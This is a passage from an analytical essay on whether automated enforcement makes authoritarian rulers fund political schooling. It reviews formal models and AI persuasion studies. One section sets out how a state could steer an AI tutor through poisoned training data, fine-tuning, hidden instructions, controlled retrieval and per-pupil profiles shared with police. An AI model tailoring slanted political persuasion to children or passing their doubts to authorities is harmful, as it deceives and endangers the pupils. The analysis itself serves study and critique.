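|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 25.0% | 42.9% | 17.9 points |
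| 0.2 | 40% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 26.8 points |
| 0.3 | 30% | 58.3% | 100% | 41.7 points |
| 0.4 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

As punishment rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the gain from schooling more than doubles, so stronger punishment makes schooling more useful over this range. At 0.4 the gain disappears, because the citizen is now frightened enough to support the ruler without a change of opinion. A ruler whose AI enforcement was improving might therefore value schools more and more until they suddenly stopped being useful for control.

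In the last row, the media praise every bad ruler, so propaganda is at its maximum even though the citizen no longer learns anything from it. Gitmez and Sonin note that this happens in their model whenever the ruler starts out popular enough. A rise in propaganda therefore does not always mean that propaganda has become more useful.

Gitmez and Sonin also assume that no ruler has the means to raise *r* as high as *p*, at which point people would support even a ruler they knew to be bad. Guriev and Treisman needed a similar assumption to keep repression from replacing every other tool. So the two theories differ on what happens while enforcement is improving, but in both, belief stops mattering if enforcement becomes perfect.

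Rulers can also get a friendlier audience by removing the people who like them least. In a second version of the model, the secret police label each citizen a sceptic or a loyalist, sometimes wrongly, and the ruler removes those labelled sceptics. The people who remain think better of the ruler, who can then use more propaganda on them. Gitmez and Sonin mention Stalin's Great Terror, when the state executed about 700,000 people and sent 800,000 more to prisons and camps while running a massive propaganda campaign.

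Automated surveillance could make this labelling more accurate, at least where people don't hide their views. But removing sceptics leaves a population that starts with a better opinion of the ruler, which is also what schooling is supposed to achieve. A ruler who could reliably find and remove sceptics might therefore use more propaganda but need schools less.

Schools may have another use in a divided country. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025) find in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* that propaganda works less well in diverse societies, so rulers there have to rely more on repression and can benefit from making the population less diverse. Mass schooling is one way to do that, because it can give children a common language and a shared view of history, which cameras can't. Iritani (2021), in *Why Some Dictators Build Schools — and Others Don't*, summarises research by Alesina,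 Giuliano and Reich, who argue that authoritarian rulers facing unrest use compulsory primary schooling to make people more alike.

### Why other models give different answers

Guriev and Treisman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly because the ruler in their model only has to prevent a revolution and gains nothing from further loyalty once revolt is hopeless. Gitmez and Sonin's ruler gains from every additional supporter, so there is always a reason to persuade more people.

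The models also treat costs differently. Guriev and Treisman's ruler has to pay for both repression and propaganda, whereas Gitmez and Sonin's pays only for repression. Treating propaganda as free may be reasonable for a television station the state already runs, but not for a school system. Gitmez and Sonin's model can therefore explain why a ruler would want more propaganda, but not why a ruler would pay teachers to deliver it.

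Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2022) reach a third answer in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*. In their model, bad news about the government may arise, and the government decides in advance how much of it to block. Blocked news reaches neither the citizen nor the government, much as when people are too frightened to complain. If bad news gets out, the government can pay to repress. If none gets out, the citizen has to judge whether there was no bad news or it was blocked.

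The same citizen thinks that 20 percent of governments are good and supports one only if she thinks the chance that it is good is at least 50 percent. The government does best by blocking a quarter of the bad news. If it blocked more, an absence of bad news would no longer be enough to win her support. Because 80 percent of governments are bad, bad news still gets out 60 percent of the time overall, and the government represses each time it does. Official propaganda adds nothing, and the state media can repeat the party line every night because the government's control comes from censorship and repression.

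In this model, cheaper repression makes censorship worth less to the government, although the government represses as often and censors as much as before. Without censorship, it would have to repress 80 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, so censorship saves it a fifth of the cost of repression. That saving is $2 billion if repression costs $10 billion, but only $20 million if machines cut the cost to $100 million. The government keeps censoring because censorship costs no money in the model, and it might stop if it had to pay for censors.

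The role of propaganda also depends on the model's assumptions. In another version, Gehlbach and colleagues let the government make mistakes when it censors, and propaganda then carries some real information when repression is expensive. They also describe a model by Carlo Horz in which thinking critically about what one hears takes effort. In that model, repression makes propaganda more extreme but less important. That combination would be easy to misread in schools, because lessons could become more strident while the ruler cared less whether anyone believed them.

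Information can also help a ruler use force. Heavy repression hides discontent from a dictator, who then may not know when to send in the police. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) shows in a formal model that partly competitive elections can ease this problem by revealing some discontent, which may allow the ruler to repress more. Schools give a ruler much less of this information, because children repeat what their teachers want to hear.

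None of these models compares a state that funds schools with one that doesn't. They show that a ruler with better enforcement could rationally want more indoctrination, but whether that ruler would pay for it depends on the price.

### What a stronger effect would be worth

In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, schooling won over 20 percent of 100,000 would-be rebels and cost $10 billion. With enforcement that stopped 99 percent of rebels, it was worth only $398 million as a means of control. Suppose that better enforcement also doubles the share whom schooling wins over, to 40 percent. The benefit becomes:

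40,000 × [$1,000,000 × 0.01 + $10,000 × 0.99] = $796 million

This is still less than a tenth of what the schools cost. Even if schooling won over every would-be rebel, it would be worth only $1.99 billion. Persuasion can become much more effective and still not be worth paying for, because each person it wins over would have done so little damage.

The stronger effect matters more while enforcement is only fairly good. With the original 20 percent, schooling stops being worth its cost once the ruler can stop just over half of all rebels. With 40 percent, it remains worthwhile until the ruler can stop about 76 percent. Complementarity could therefore keep schools open longer as enforcement improves, perhaps for decades if progress is slow.

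At 99 percent, political teaching would have to cost less than $796 per child over all the years of schooling to be worth funding for control alone. A few hours of patriotic lessons might cost less than that if the school were already funded for other reasons, but a complete school system would cost more.

### Other reasons to keep teaching belief

A ruler might also pay for indoctrination as insurance in case the machines failed or somebody else took control of them. Suppose enforcement has a one-in-twenty chance of being out of action when the children have grown up. With the original numbers, schooling would then be worth its cost if each rebel did about $9.6 million of harm during the breakdown, or nearly $1 trillion for all 100,000 rebels. A ruler who expected to lose the country in a breakdown might well put the loss that high, so insurance can justify even expensive schools.

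There is some evidence that the effects of what schools teach can outlast a regime's hold on power. Tetteh and Edgell cite research finding that communist parties in Europe were more likely to keep power after the transition to democracy in countries where mass education began under communism. In Taiwan, people who had spent longer under the Kuomintang's indoctrination curriculum were more likely to support the party after it lost power. They were also less likely to vote, which would suit a ruler who mainly wanted people to stay out of politics.

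Insurance of this kind works only if people believe the lessons. Someone who has learned to recite them under surveillance may stop when the surveillance does. The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* describes research on East German officials. Those who had done compulsory military service rose higher in the state hierarchy than those from age groups that conscription had missed, but the service had probably not made them believe in socialism. A ruler with better surveillance would see more displays of loyalty but might find it harder to tell which were sincere, and therefore whether people would stay loyal if the surveillance failed.

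What the schools taught would also matter if someone else seized the machines. People who had learned to obey whoever was in charge would obey the person who had just taken control. For schooling to protect a ruler against a coup, it would have to teach loyalty to a particular party, family or constitution. A second set of machines or a small human guard could also protect the ruler, and might be cheaper than educating everyone.

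The ruler also doesn't have to pay to punish believers. This direct saving is small if stopping each rebel is cheap, but enforcement may work well only while dissent is rare. China's surveillance system was much better at finding individual organisers than at dealing with the widespread anger of November 2022. Political teaching could make enforcement more effective by keeping the number of angry people below what the system can handle. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the chance of stopping each rebel is the same however many there are.

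Better enforcement could also make educating people less dangerous for rulers. *Education and propaganda* (Testa, 2018) models a dictatorship in which education makes people more productive, which gives the state more to tax, but also more politically active. In the model, propaganda in schools deters opposition, which can lead a ruler to fund education that would otherwise be too risky. Machines that made revolt hopeless would reduce the same risk, and automated censorship might even have reassured the English elites who feared mass literacy.

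But this is more a reason to fund schools than to indoctrinate people. If machines deterred opposition, the ruler in Testa's model could educate people without the propaganda. And if the state no longer needed their labour, it would gain little tax revenue from educating them. The lower risk of opposition would matter only to a ruler who had some other reason to want schools, such as parents' votes or a belief that children should learn.

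Some rulers want people to believe for its own sake. Tetteh and Edgell cite research finding that fascist parties were more likely to centralise primary schools, because they wanted to remake society in their own image. In Turkmenistan, Saparmurat Niyazov made his own book required reading in every school and university, and claimed that students who read it three times would go to heaven. A ruler like this keeps teaching even when people obey, because obedience is only part of the aim. Better enforcement would make it easier to keep children in class, monitor their teachers and block rival ideas.

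This is the best reason to expect some schools to survive perfect enforcement, because it doesn't depend on rebels doing any harm. Strictly, though, it is not the control motive. It also depends on who rules, since a cynical successor with the same machines might see no reason to keep funding the schools.

### Where surveillance and political schooling have grown together

If better enforcement makes a ruler want more indoctrination, the two should grow together. The widest cross-country comparison covers only part of this, because it looks at how digital tools affect older forms of repression and leaves out schools.

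*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) uses V-Dem's ratings by country experts to study dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. Its index of digital repression combines how far governments monitor, censor or shut down social media, filter or shut down the internet, and create their own social media. When a dictatorship's score rose by one point, a little more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percent. The chance of a protest in any given year was 58 percent.

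Frantz and colleagues then asked whether governments that could prevent protests in this way needed less violence. They found that increases in digital repression went with increases in torture and political killing, even when they left out years of civil war. They suggest that surveillance helps governments choose targets, which makes violence less likely to hit bystanders and provoke a backlash. In Egypt, for example, the government used software on dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their movements, and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures.

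This is evidence against the view that rulers drop old tools as soon as they get new ones. However, rulers may combine surveillance with arrests for a reason that doesn't apply to schools. Police use surveillance to identify whom to arrest, but teachers can give the same lesson on loyalty without knowing what their students have posted online. The data also end in 2017, and the index includes crude measures such as switching off the internet, so the study can't show what happens when enforcement no longer needs people.

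The University of Oxford's *Authoritarian tactics* describes a study of 229 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Of the strategies the researchers examined, indoctrination through the media and repression of civil liberties best explained how long regimes lasted. Rulers may therefore have good reason to use both. But each can help a regime survive without making the other more effective, and the media reach people much more cheaply than schools do.

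Xinjiang, in western China, has some of the most intensive surveillance in the world. Police there have combined checkpoints, cameras and phone searches with a data system that flags people for investigation. In 2023 UN human rights experts warned that Xinjiang was expanding state boarding schools that taught Uyghur children almost entirely in Mandarin and separated them from their families. That year UN experts also said that a similar system affected about a million Tibetan children. They feared forced assimilation in both places. China rejects these criticisms, saying that boarding schools serve children in thinly populated areas and that families choose them freely.

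If the UN experts are right, a government with unusually powerful surveillance has funded one of the most expensive kinds of schooling. The state has a reason to use both, because police can use software to learn what a family says at home, while a boarding school can keep a child away from that home for most of the week. But much of the teaching seems to be about language and national identity, which a government may want to teach whether or not rebellion is likely. Xinjiang's surveillance has also always relied on large numbers of police, so it is not automated enforcement.

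Russia's schools became more political before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *Indoctrination in Russia* (2024), which uses the *Varieties of Indoctrination* data up to 2021, Vladimir Putin wanted schools to teach patriotic values from the early 2000s but had limited success at first. In 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, the government put new effort into patriotic education and restricted what people could say in class. Gitmez and Sonin write that since the invasion in February 2022, the government has closed independent media, arrested or driven out thousands of opponents and imprisoned opposition politicians for between 8 and 25 years. In September 2022 it also introduced a weekly patriotic school lesson called "Important Conversations".

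Gitmez and Sonin treat the rise in both repression and propaganda as an example of complementarity. The pattern fits their model better than Gehlbach and colleagues' model, in which a less popular government represses more but censors less, because people no longer trust it when it says nothing. But the war gave the Russian government a separate reason for each policy. It needed to silence critics at once, and it needed young men who would be willing to fight in later years. Patriotic lessons could help make young men willing to fight even if they had no effect on critics.

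A single threat can make a ruler invest in both policing and schooling, even if they are substitutes. After a burglary, a family may buy both a better lock and a dog, although each makes the other less necessary. In Paglayan's theory, mass violence leads rulers to build schools, but it could easily lead them to hire more police as well. Historians would then see policing and schooling rise together, even if a ruler with perfect police would never have built the schools.

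A better test would look for places where enforcement improved for reasons other than unrest, and check whether political teaching then changed. The data from Frantz and colleagues could be a starting point, because they measure governments' digital capacity separately from their level of repression. If greater capacity led to higher indoctrination scores in countries that faced no new threat, that would be much stronger evidence for complementarity. Xu's study of the Golden Shield came closer to this design, but did not measure what teachers taught.

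## How AI tutors could teach a state's ideology

A ruler with very good enforcement might still pay for political teaching if it were cheap enough, which in the earlier illustration meant at most $796 per child. An AI tutor might cost less than that and might also persuade pupils better than a textbook. The evidence comes from tests of language models, experiments on adults and governments' published plans.

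### How a state could steer a tutor

Imagine a country whose army shot dozens of striking miners forty years ago, and where the same party has governed ever since. The official account is that foreign agents turned a pay dispute into an armed revolt. The state could intervene at several points to get an AI tutor to teach this account.

An AI tutor could learn the state's ideology from its training data. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, so it tends to repeat the accounts that appear most often there. If state newspapers produced most of the national-language text about a strike, the model will lean towards the official account without further instruction.

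Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that about 1.6 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a public training collection shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. These documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent in some cases.

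Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on state-scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, while the retrained one answered that it is not and cited the "people's democracy". The same training would probably have less effect on a model already trained on a lot of Chinese text.

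States may have more influence in languages with little text online. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur web pages in a large training collection, compared with 0.2 percent of the Chinese ones. The Uyghur figure may include outlets from more than one state, so it doesn't measure any single government's influence.

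After this first stage, developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers. A state could supply approved answers about the strike and thousands of other subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and found that it seldom refused sensitive questions outright. More often it replaced critical material with ideologically aligned framing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carries over to other models trained on its output. This suggests that at least some of the censorship is in the model itself, not only in a filter the company could switch off.

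Standing instructions are text that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. They are quicker to change than training, and the operator could use them to make the tutor blame foreign agents for the strike. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to ignore its instructions, so a state would probably want to use training as well.

Many AI systems also look up documents before they answer, and a state could decide which documents a tutor can find. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and found that when the models retrieved a country's state media, their answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

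Finally, the state could store a profile of each pupil's past questions, marks and interests, and give it to the model at the start of every lesson. The tutor could then choose a different argument for each pupil before the pupil types anything, whereas the other methods can give every pupil the same slant.

### One lesson for two pupils

Suppose Ana and Daniel are twelve and both have a lesson on the strike. Ana's grandfather was one of the miners, and she doubts that foreigners had anything to do with it. Daniel accepts the official account but wonders why there has been no real election since. Their textbook has one page on the strike. It can leave out their doubts or include answers to both, but reading the answer to Daniel's may give Ana a doubt she didn't have.

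The tutor could admit to Ana that the miners were badly paid and her grandfather had good reason to be angry, then argue that foreign agents took advantage of men like him. It could tell Daniel about a neighbouring country that held elections after a similar revolt and fell into civil war. Weeks later, Ana's maths exercise might be about how much miners' wages have risen, and Daniel's reading exercise about a refugee from the neighbouring country.

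A tutor could slant its lessons about wages or the civil war without saying anything false. Shu, Karell and colleagues (*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, 2026) tested how much slanted but accurate accounts can influence readers' opinions. They asked 1,912 people in the United States to read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read ones that the AI model GPT-4o wrote with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no requested slant. The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

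Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal summaries moved opinions 0.28 standard deviations in a liberal direction, and the conservative ones moved them 0.13 in a conservative direction. Even the summaries with no requested slant moved opinions 0.14 in a liberal direction. These shifts are about as large as those from China's new politics textbooks, but Shu and colleagues measured them right after people finished reading. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative, whereas a ruler mostly wants to reach the pupils who disagree.

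Every reader in a group got the same summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what personalisation would add. The tutor may not need a profile to answer Ana if she mentions her grandfather, since any chatbot can respond to that. The profile matters when she doesn't mention him, or when the tutor returns to the subject in a maths lesson.

### Teaching without relying on teachers

A government that teaches ideology through human teachers needs many thousands of them to cooperate. Nineteenth-century states trained teachers in state colleges and inspected their lessons, but could never be sure of their loyalty. A teacher who disagreed with a lesson about a strike could skip it, rush through it or read it out in a bored voice, and an inspector who came once a year might never find out.

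An AI tutor has no political career or family history that might make it sympathise with the miners. The state could also change what its tutors teach faster than it could replace textbooks. China took about six years to bring its new politics textbooks to every province. A state with AI tutors could remove a minister who fell out with the president from every history lesson by the next morning.

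AI tutors would remove one of the hardest parts of indoctrination, which is training and inspecting loyal teachers. A weak state that could never have done this might be able to buy a tutor instead. Language models don't always give the same answer, so some pupils would still hear things the state disliked. But a second AI system could check the transcripts more thoroughly than any inspectorate could check lessons.

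If schools kept human teachers to supervise, those teachers could still influence pupils. A child who has just read that foreign agents organised a strike may look up to see whether the teacher believes it.

### A tutor that keeps records

An AI tutor can store every question and answer, while a human teacher forgets most of what thirty children say in a day. To persuade a student who doubts the official account, the tutor has to find out that she doubts it and why. The police would find the same information useful, especially because it also suggests what her family says at home.

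Unlike a teacher with a class of thirty, an AI tutor could use surveillance data to choose its arguments for each pupil, and its lessons would give the police more data. A ruler would therefore have a reason to combine tutoring with surveillance whether or not fear makes people easier to persuade, as Gitmez and Sonin theorize.

But each use can spoil the other. If Ana learns that the tutor reports doubts, she will recite the official account and keep her doubts to herself. The tutor will then give her lessons meant for a loyal pupil, and the police will have a misleading file on her. Yang found the same authoritarian data problem in censorship. A government could promise never to punish a child for asking a question, but one well-known arrest might stop children from believing it.

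Younger children may not think of hiding anything, and some older ones may confide in a machine that seems to care about them. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read conversations with two chatbots, one that tried to build a relationship with the user and one with a more transparent style. The first appealed to them, especially to those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable. The study measured trust and liking, so it doesn't show whether such a chatbot could change their politics.

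### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model told to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Those told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

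Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on those answers together with details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Conversation mattered much more. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more.

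Every model could respond to what people typed, whether or not it had personal data about them. The experiment therefore shows only that knowing about someone in advance adds little, and answering Ana's particular doubts could still be useful. If this is also true of pupils, a stored profile might be useful to a ruler mainly for surveillance.

Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personal data raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 64 percent. Some of that gain may come from the AI rather than the data, because *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a review of the field, describes GPT-4 with personal data as outperforming human debaters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more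 money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A tutor with a mistaken profile of a pupil, perhaps because she had been hiding her views, might therefore persuade her less than a textbook would.

The amount of information seems to matter more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a person's, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

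The claims did not need to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive but reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. A ruler who wanted pupils to believe the official account might not mind that loss of accuracy, though a school that wanted to teach history would consider it a serious fault.

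The effects of a single conversation fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the later experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had also persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on whether they donated again. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgements lasted at least two weeks and grew.

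A tutor would talk to pupils nearly every day for years, so the fading might not matter much if each lesson renewed the effect. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher on the history experiment, thinks its modest effects could compound in people who use chatbots often, according to *AI's hidden bias* (AlphaGalileo). Pupils might instead get used to the tutor's arguments and stop listening. *Talk2AI* (2026) had people discuss the same topic with an AI every week, but only for four weeks, and its topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most earlier studies used a single, simplified encounter.

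None of these persuasion experiments shows what years of political lessons from an AI would do to a child. Children may be easier to persuade than adults, as rulers have long assumed, but they may also understand fewer of the 37 claims. The adults had agreed to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such long conversations outside a paid survey. A compulsory school can make pupils sit through the conversations but not think about them. Changing someone's opinion about a British policy is also much easier than making them loyal to a government in a crisis.

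### What governments are doing now

China already regulates the values in AI output. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they would apply to an AI tutor that a company sold to parents there.

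China's education ministry and four other government departments issued a plan, dated 2 April 2026, to spread AI through Chinese education by 2030. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *AI + Education Action Plan* (2026). The plan includes personalised tutoring, according to Caixin's *China Unveils National 'AI+Education' Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN's *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026) reports that AI will also mark homework, answer pupils' questions and analyse how teachers behave in class. That analysis could help the state supervise the human teachers it keeps.

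The most direct sign of an ideological purpose is a passage about data, which GMT8 Press published in English. It calls for a national collection of basic material for AI, covering ideological and political education as well as school subjects and scientific research. China's 2025 guide to generative AI in primary and secondary schools, which CSET also translated, names Xi Jinping Thought as its guiding ideology. That is weaker evidence, because an official document can cite the leader's ideas in its opening lines without changing what is taught.

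China also has an app for political study, Xuexi Qiangguo, which the technology company Alibaba developed. It is meant to teach users Xi Jinping Thought and shows them approved articles. According to Waight and colleagues, the Party's Publicity Department was reportedly involved. The app clearly teaches ideology, but it distributes articles and does not adapt to a child as a tutor would.

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced an agreement with El Salvador's government to bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 state schools within two years. The company promised over a million pupils tutoring that follows the curriculum and adjusts to each child's pace, preferences and level (xAI, 2025). The country's wider reform, which has World Bank support, began with ten schools in 2024. By October 2026 it had reached 1,000 schools and included virtual tutors and real-time tracking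 of what pupils learn, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026).

*El Salvador to use Elon Musk's Grok in public education* reports that President Nayib Bukele's school reform stresses discipline and courtesy and bans "inclusive language". Tutors that follow the curriculum could pass on those rules, and the tracking system could in principle record opinions as well as marks. But these possibilities are not evidence that the government uses tutors to teach loyalty to Bukele. So far the scheme shows that a state can put AI tutors into many schools quickly.

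The agreement also makes the government dependent on xAI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to its suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier's decisions can greatly affect what a model says. Shu and colleagues mention that xAI's Grok produced racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions. A government that wanted reliable political lessons would therefore need its own model or close control over someone else's.

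Other governments have chosen more modest uses, such as Saudi Arabia's planned AI assistant for teachers. The evidence for ideological intent is strongest in China, where the law restricts AI output and the education plan includes political material. But even that evidence doesn't show that an AI tutor already tailors its political arguments to each pupil.

### Whether pupils would believe an official tutor

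Pupils would know who provided the tutor, which could make them trust it less. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States discuss economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first read information suggesting that it was biased against their side, and one version included a photograph of the head of OpenAI beside a politician from the opposing party. ChatGPT persuaded these people less. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning can also help people resist AI political persuasion.

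beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* summarises research in which people wrote with an AI that suggested biased text. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, mostly without their noticing, and warnings before or after the task made no difference. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that argues with them than one that finishes their sentences. If so, a tutor that helped Ana write her essay about the strike might influence her more than one that debated it with her.

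Pupils could also avoid the lesson while appearing to take it, by learning which answers the tutor accepts or asking another chatbot to write them. A ruler who mainly wanted to show strength could accept this, but not one who wanted loyalty that would last even if the machines failed.

Another AI system might also tell pupils that the official account of the strike was wrong. Some developers deliberately work against state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training data. A pupil who could use such a model would have a patient, knowledgeable alternative to official teaching, which few children in nineteenth-century Prussia had.

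But the state may influence foreign models too. When Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the regime where the media were less free. A government that has controlled newspapers for decades may therefore already have influenced the chatbots its pupils would use to check the tutor.

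### Whether individual messages beat public ones

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Gitmez and Sonin find that when citizens choose their own source of information, a ruler gains nothing by offering different sources of propaganda to different people instead of one public message to everyone.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose pupils support a ruler only if they think the ruler is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Before the lesson, a sceptical pupil puts the chance at 20 percent and a more trusting one puts it at 40 percent. Lessons always praise good rulers and sometimes praise bad ones, and pupils know how often. The sceptical pupil will support a praised ruler if lessons praise up to a quarter of bad rulers, while the trusting pupil will do so if lessons praise up to two-thirds of them.

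| Lesson | Chance that the sceptical pupil supports a bad ruler | Chance that the trusting pupil supports a bad ruler |
|---|---|---|
| One lesson, designed for the sceptical pupil | 25% | 25% |
| One lesson, designed for the trusting pupil | 0% | 67% |
| A different lesson for each | 25% | 67% |

Separate lessons give the ruler the best result with both pupils. But if the trusting pupil could choose, she would take the sceptic's lesson, because it exposes three-quarters of bad rulers and hers exposes only a third. The ruler would then gain nothing from writing two lessons.

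A compulsory tutor takes away that choice, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. Gitmez and Sonin accept that a ruler who knows what each citizen thinks can gain from sending individual messages, provided that citizens have no other sources and don't find out what the others hear. Their example is Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech denouncing Stalin. Local party secretaries received it in writing, ordinary members heard it at special meetings, and the rest of the population was not supposed to know about it. Khrushchev could use party membership to sort people by presumed loyalty.

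Making the tutor compulsory meets only some of these conditions. It ensures that every pupil gets the right lesson, but doesn't stop them from asking a grandfather or a foreign chatbot about it afterwards. The tutor's records could reveal what each pupil thinks, but sceptics have the most reason to hide their views. The model also assumes that people know how biased their source is. Young children may not, which could make both kinds of lesson more effective than in the example.

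Pupils also talk to each other. If Ana and Daniel compared their lessons at break, he would learn that the miners had been badly paid, and she would start to wonder about the elections. A ruler who wanted the full benefit of individual lessons would have to keep pupils from discussing them with each other, which is hard to do in a school.

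## Whether a tutor could replace the school

A ruler who didn't want pupils to compare lessons could close the school and have AI tutors teach them at home. This looks affordable, because software could do most of the teaching for a few dollars a year. It is much less clear that a tutor could produce as much obedience as a school. The evidence comes from school budgets, the illustrative model, trials of AI tutors, and research on what children do when school is closed and how people respond to messages they hear alone. None of the trials tested political lessons.

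### What a school and a tutor cost

Governments in the OECD spent an average of $12,051 per primary pupil in 2022, adjusted for price differences between countries, according to the OECD's *How are primary and lower secondary education financed?* Luxembourg spent $25,482, while Mexico and Peru spent less than $3,000. Vietnam, a middle-income country where pupils learn a lot, spent $1,391 per student on the same basis, according to the World Bank's *How to boost learning in low-income countries*. Every low-income country with data spent less than $337 per primary pupil, or roughly $110 at market exchange rates.

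AI tutors cost far less than schools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the cost of using Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, at roughly $15 per student a year. In Malawi, EdTech Hub estimated the cost of giving children across the country tablets that teach reading and maths, including hardware, maintenance and staff. Its estimate was similar to the $6 to $8 per child given by VSO, a charity that supports the government's tablet programme. The Malawian software adapts to each child but doesn't hold conversations, so a conversational AI tutor might cost more.

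| Type of teaching | Cost per pupil per year | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school, OECD average | $12,051 | $120,510 |
| School, Vietnam | $1,391 | $13,910 |
| Primary school, low-income countries | under $337 | under $3,370 |
| Tablet in a Malawian learning centre | $30 | $300 |
| Khanmigo in Tennessee | about $15 | about $150 |
| Tablet in a Malawian classroom | $7 | $70 |
| Tablet in a Malawian home | $6 | $60 |

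Only the school figures adjust for local prices, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. More importantly, most of the tutor figures leave out the cost of the adults in the room. Pupils in Tennessee used Khanmigo in small remedial maths classes that the schools already staffed. In Malawi, about five children share each tablet, each using it for 30 to 60 minutes a day, and teachers still give ordinary lessons (Rabana, 2024, in *Edtech in Africa*).

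An adult paid $30,000 a year to supervise 50 children would cost $600 per child, forty times as much as Khanmigo. A tutor is therefore a very cheap replacement for school only if children will use it without an adult present, or if machines can supervise them.

### What a cheap tutor changes in the illustration

In the earlier example, schooling a million children cost $10 billion and won 20,000 would-be rebels over. Suppose an AI tutor costs $100 per pupil over ten years, or $100 million for the cohort, and wins over just as many.

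| Enforcement | Benefit to the ruler | School at $10 billion | Tutor at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 50% of rebels at $10,000 each | $10.1 billion | Worth its cost | Worth its cost |
| Stops 99% at $10,000 each | $398 million | Not worth its cost | Worth its cost |
| Stops 99.99% at $100 each | $4 million | Not worth its cost | Not worth its cost |

When enforcement stops 99 percent of rebels, rulers would still fund ideological teaching, but not conventional schools. The tutor doesn't need to be as persuasive as the school, because it would cover its cost by persuading about 5,000 people.

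When enforcement is nearly perfect and nearly free, the ruler drops the tutor too. The benefit is only $4 per child over ten years, and even a tutor that won over every would-be rebel would be worth $20 million. The state might still cheaply add political lessons to a tutor it provided for other subjects.

A cheap tutor could also displace schools well before enforcement was good, so the price of teaching may matter more than the quality of the police to a ruler who cares only about control. A ruler who can stop only 30 percent of rebels gains about $4 billion from schooling after paying for it. The tutor would leave that ruler better off than the school does if it won over about 5,900 people, less than a third as many as the school.

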